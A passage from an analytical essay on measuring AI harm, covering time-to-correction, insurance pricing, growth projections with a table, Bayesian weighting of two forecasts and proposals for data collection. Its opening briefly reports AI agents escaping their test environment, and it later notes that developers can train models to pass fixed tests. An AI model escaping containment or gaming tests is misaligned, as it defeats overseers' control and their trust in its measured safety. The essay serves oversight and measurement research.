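The time from incident to correction is a more relevant measure, if it runs until someone confirms that the correction works. OpenAI's first repair after its agents escaped their test environment failed within four days, so a measure based on company announcements would have recorded a quick success. No industry-wide figure exists. Researchers could create one by turning each published failure into a test, then counting the days until every leading model passes it. The Firefox experiment shows why the measure should also include the time a repair takes to reach users.

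### Insurance and the largest losses

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately. If AI follows the engineered-systems forecast, they should become willing to cover it explicitly and charge less for the same amount of use. Most of their exposure to AI risk is now in policies that don't mention AI, exclusions are becoming more common, and no price series exists. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and standards.

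Insurance prices and exclusions also reflect things other than the harm rate. Insurers may exclude AI because they lack data or fear many claims at once. Terrorism insurance collapsed after September 11, although no hijackers have since repeated the attack. According to Trout and colleagues, the collapse froze construction and grounded flights.

The largest loss of the year is even harder to interpret, because it tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if neither the technology nor the typical incident becomes more dangerous. If AI losses followed the distribution that fits nuclear accidents, with *α* at 0.55, doubling the number of incidents would typically make the year's largest loss about 3.5 times as large. This effect could explain some of the increase in severity that Trout and colleagues describe, from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in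 2025. The largest loss is still worth tracking because the largest losses may account for most of the total harm, but it is weak evidence for either forecast.

### A projection with real growth figures

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates from chip sales and an index of chip performance that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If use grew as fast, the harm rate would have to fall by about 78% (1 − 1/4.6) in that year to keep total harm level. If the harm rate fell by 7%, as in aviation, total harm would be about 4.3 times as high (4.6 × 0.93).

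Other measures grew at different speeds. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the amount of text AI chips could process with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the amount companies actually process grows roughly tenfold. The last column of the table uses a 56% yearly fall in the harm rate, which Trout and colleagues' figures imply for 2023–2025.

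| Measure of use | Growth in a year | Fall in harm rate needed to keep total harm level | Total harm if the rate falls 7% | Total harm if the rate falls 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.6 times | 62% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Text that chips could process | 3.4 times | 71% | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 78% | 4.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Text actually processed | 10 times | 90% | 9.3 times | 4.4 times |

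Total harm rises in every row of the table, even when AI becomes safer much faster than airliners did. In the short run, total harm also can't show whether AI is improving at aviation's pace. If use grows 4.6-fold, total harm would grow 4.6-fold at a constant harm rate and 4.3-fold at aviation's pace, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty about how fast use is growing.

Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. If use grew 4.6-fold in the first year, threefold in the second and twofold in the third, while the harm rate fell by 56% each year, total harm would reach 2.7 times its starting level after two years, then fall to 2.4 times after three. If the harm rate fell by only 7% a year, total harm would be 22 times its starting level after three years and still rising.

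Chip capacity is a poor measure of use. Epoch AI warns that its data on chip memory cover chips shipped, some of which companies may never use, and that older chips wear out or lose value. The number of agents that chips can run also depends heavily on the model. Stewart reports that the chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 million to 170 million of the most advanced agents at once, or almost 2 billion cheaper ones.

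The proxy could be wrong in either direction. More efficient models let companies do more tasks with the same chips, so use may be growing faster than capacity. But companies also give agents longer tasks, which take more computing each, so the number of tasks may be growing more slowly than capacity. Measures of computing also don't reflect how much damage a task can do. A long task in which an agent controls a bank account can do more damage than a short answer to a question.

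### How to weight the two forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure which base rate applies can give each a weight and revise the weights as evidence arrives. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one forecast is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

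Suppose a forecaster gives the engineered-systems forecast a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2) of being right about accidental harm from AI agents. Independent testers then turn the break-ins of 2026 into test scenarios, changing the details so that developers can't prepare for them. The forecaster decides in advance to count the result as good if the next generation of every leading model repeats fewer than 5% of the failures. She gives a good result a 60% chance if the engineered-systems forecast is right and a 20% chance if the software forecast is.

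| Result | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance that the engineered-systems forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model repeats fewer than 5% of the failures | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| At least one model repeats more | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

For comparison, suppose she thinks the number of recorded incidents has a 95% chance of rising under the engineered-systems forecast and a 98% chance under the software forecast. A rise would lower her confidence in the engineered-systems forecast only from 33.3% to 32.6%.

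She can also use the weights to predict total harm. If use grows 4.6-fold and the harm rate halves under the engineered-systems forecast, total harm will be 2.3 times as high. If the rate stays the same under the software forecast, total harm will be 4.6 times as high. With a weight of one-third on the engineered-systems forecast and two-thirds on the software forecast, the average is about 3.8. A good test result would lower it to 3.2, and a bad one would raise it to 4.1. She should report both outcomes as well as the average, because neither forecast predicts the average.

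She could easily count the same evidence twice. A second test with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her confidence from 60% to 82% if it were independent of the first. If it used similar scenarios on the same models, its ratio given the first result might be only 1.3, which would raise her confidence to about 66%. She also needs separate weights for different uses of AI, because a good record for driverless taxis is weak evidence about chatbots.

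The weights describe what the forecaster knows. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this kind of uncertainty with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. Some of the uncertainty about AI's base rate is similar, but much of the rest depends on what companies and governments decide to do.

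### Who would have to collect the data

AI developers would have to supply the usage figures. Each quarter, they could publish the number of tasks or hours of agent work for each type of use, as Waymo publishes its miles. If the totals are commercially sensitive, an auditor could publish only their growth since a base year, which is enough to show whether the harm rate is rising or falling. GovAI also wants lawmakers to specify which records developers must preserve, so that investigators can determine when a failure began and when a fix took effect.

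Governments are best placed to collect reports of incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, and propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Until such reporting exists, researchers have to rely on the public databases, whose counts Mengesha and colleagues consider a reasonable lower bound for most harms because so many go unreported. Databases should record both when each incident happened and when someone reported it, because the method in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* needs both dates to correct for reporting delays.

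Independent testers would maintain the collection of known failures and test every new version against it, including minor updates. They would have to keep some scenarios secret and let attackers adapt their methods, since developers can train a model to pass any fixed test.

Insurers could pool their claims in a shared database. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice data to develop better practices that helped cut deaths sharply, according to Trout and colleagues. They suggest that the association of US state insurance regulators collect the number of AI policies, the premiums paid and the share of premiums that goes to claims. With those figures, researchers could tell whether prices were falling because AI had become safer or because insurers were competing harder.

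Of all these data, usage figures should come first, because developers already have them and nobody can calculate a reliable harm rate without them.
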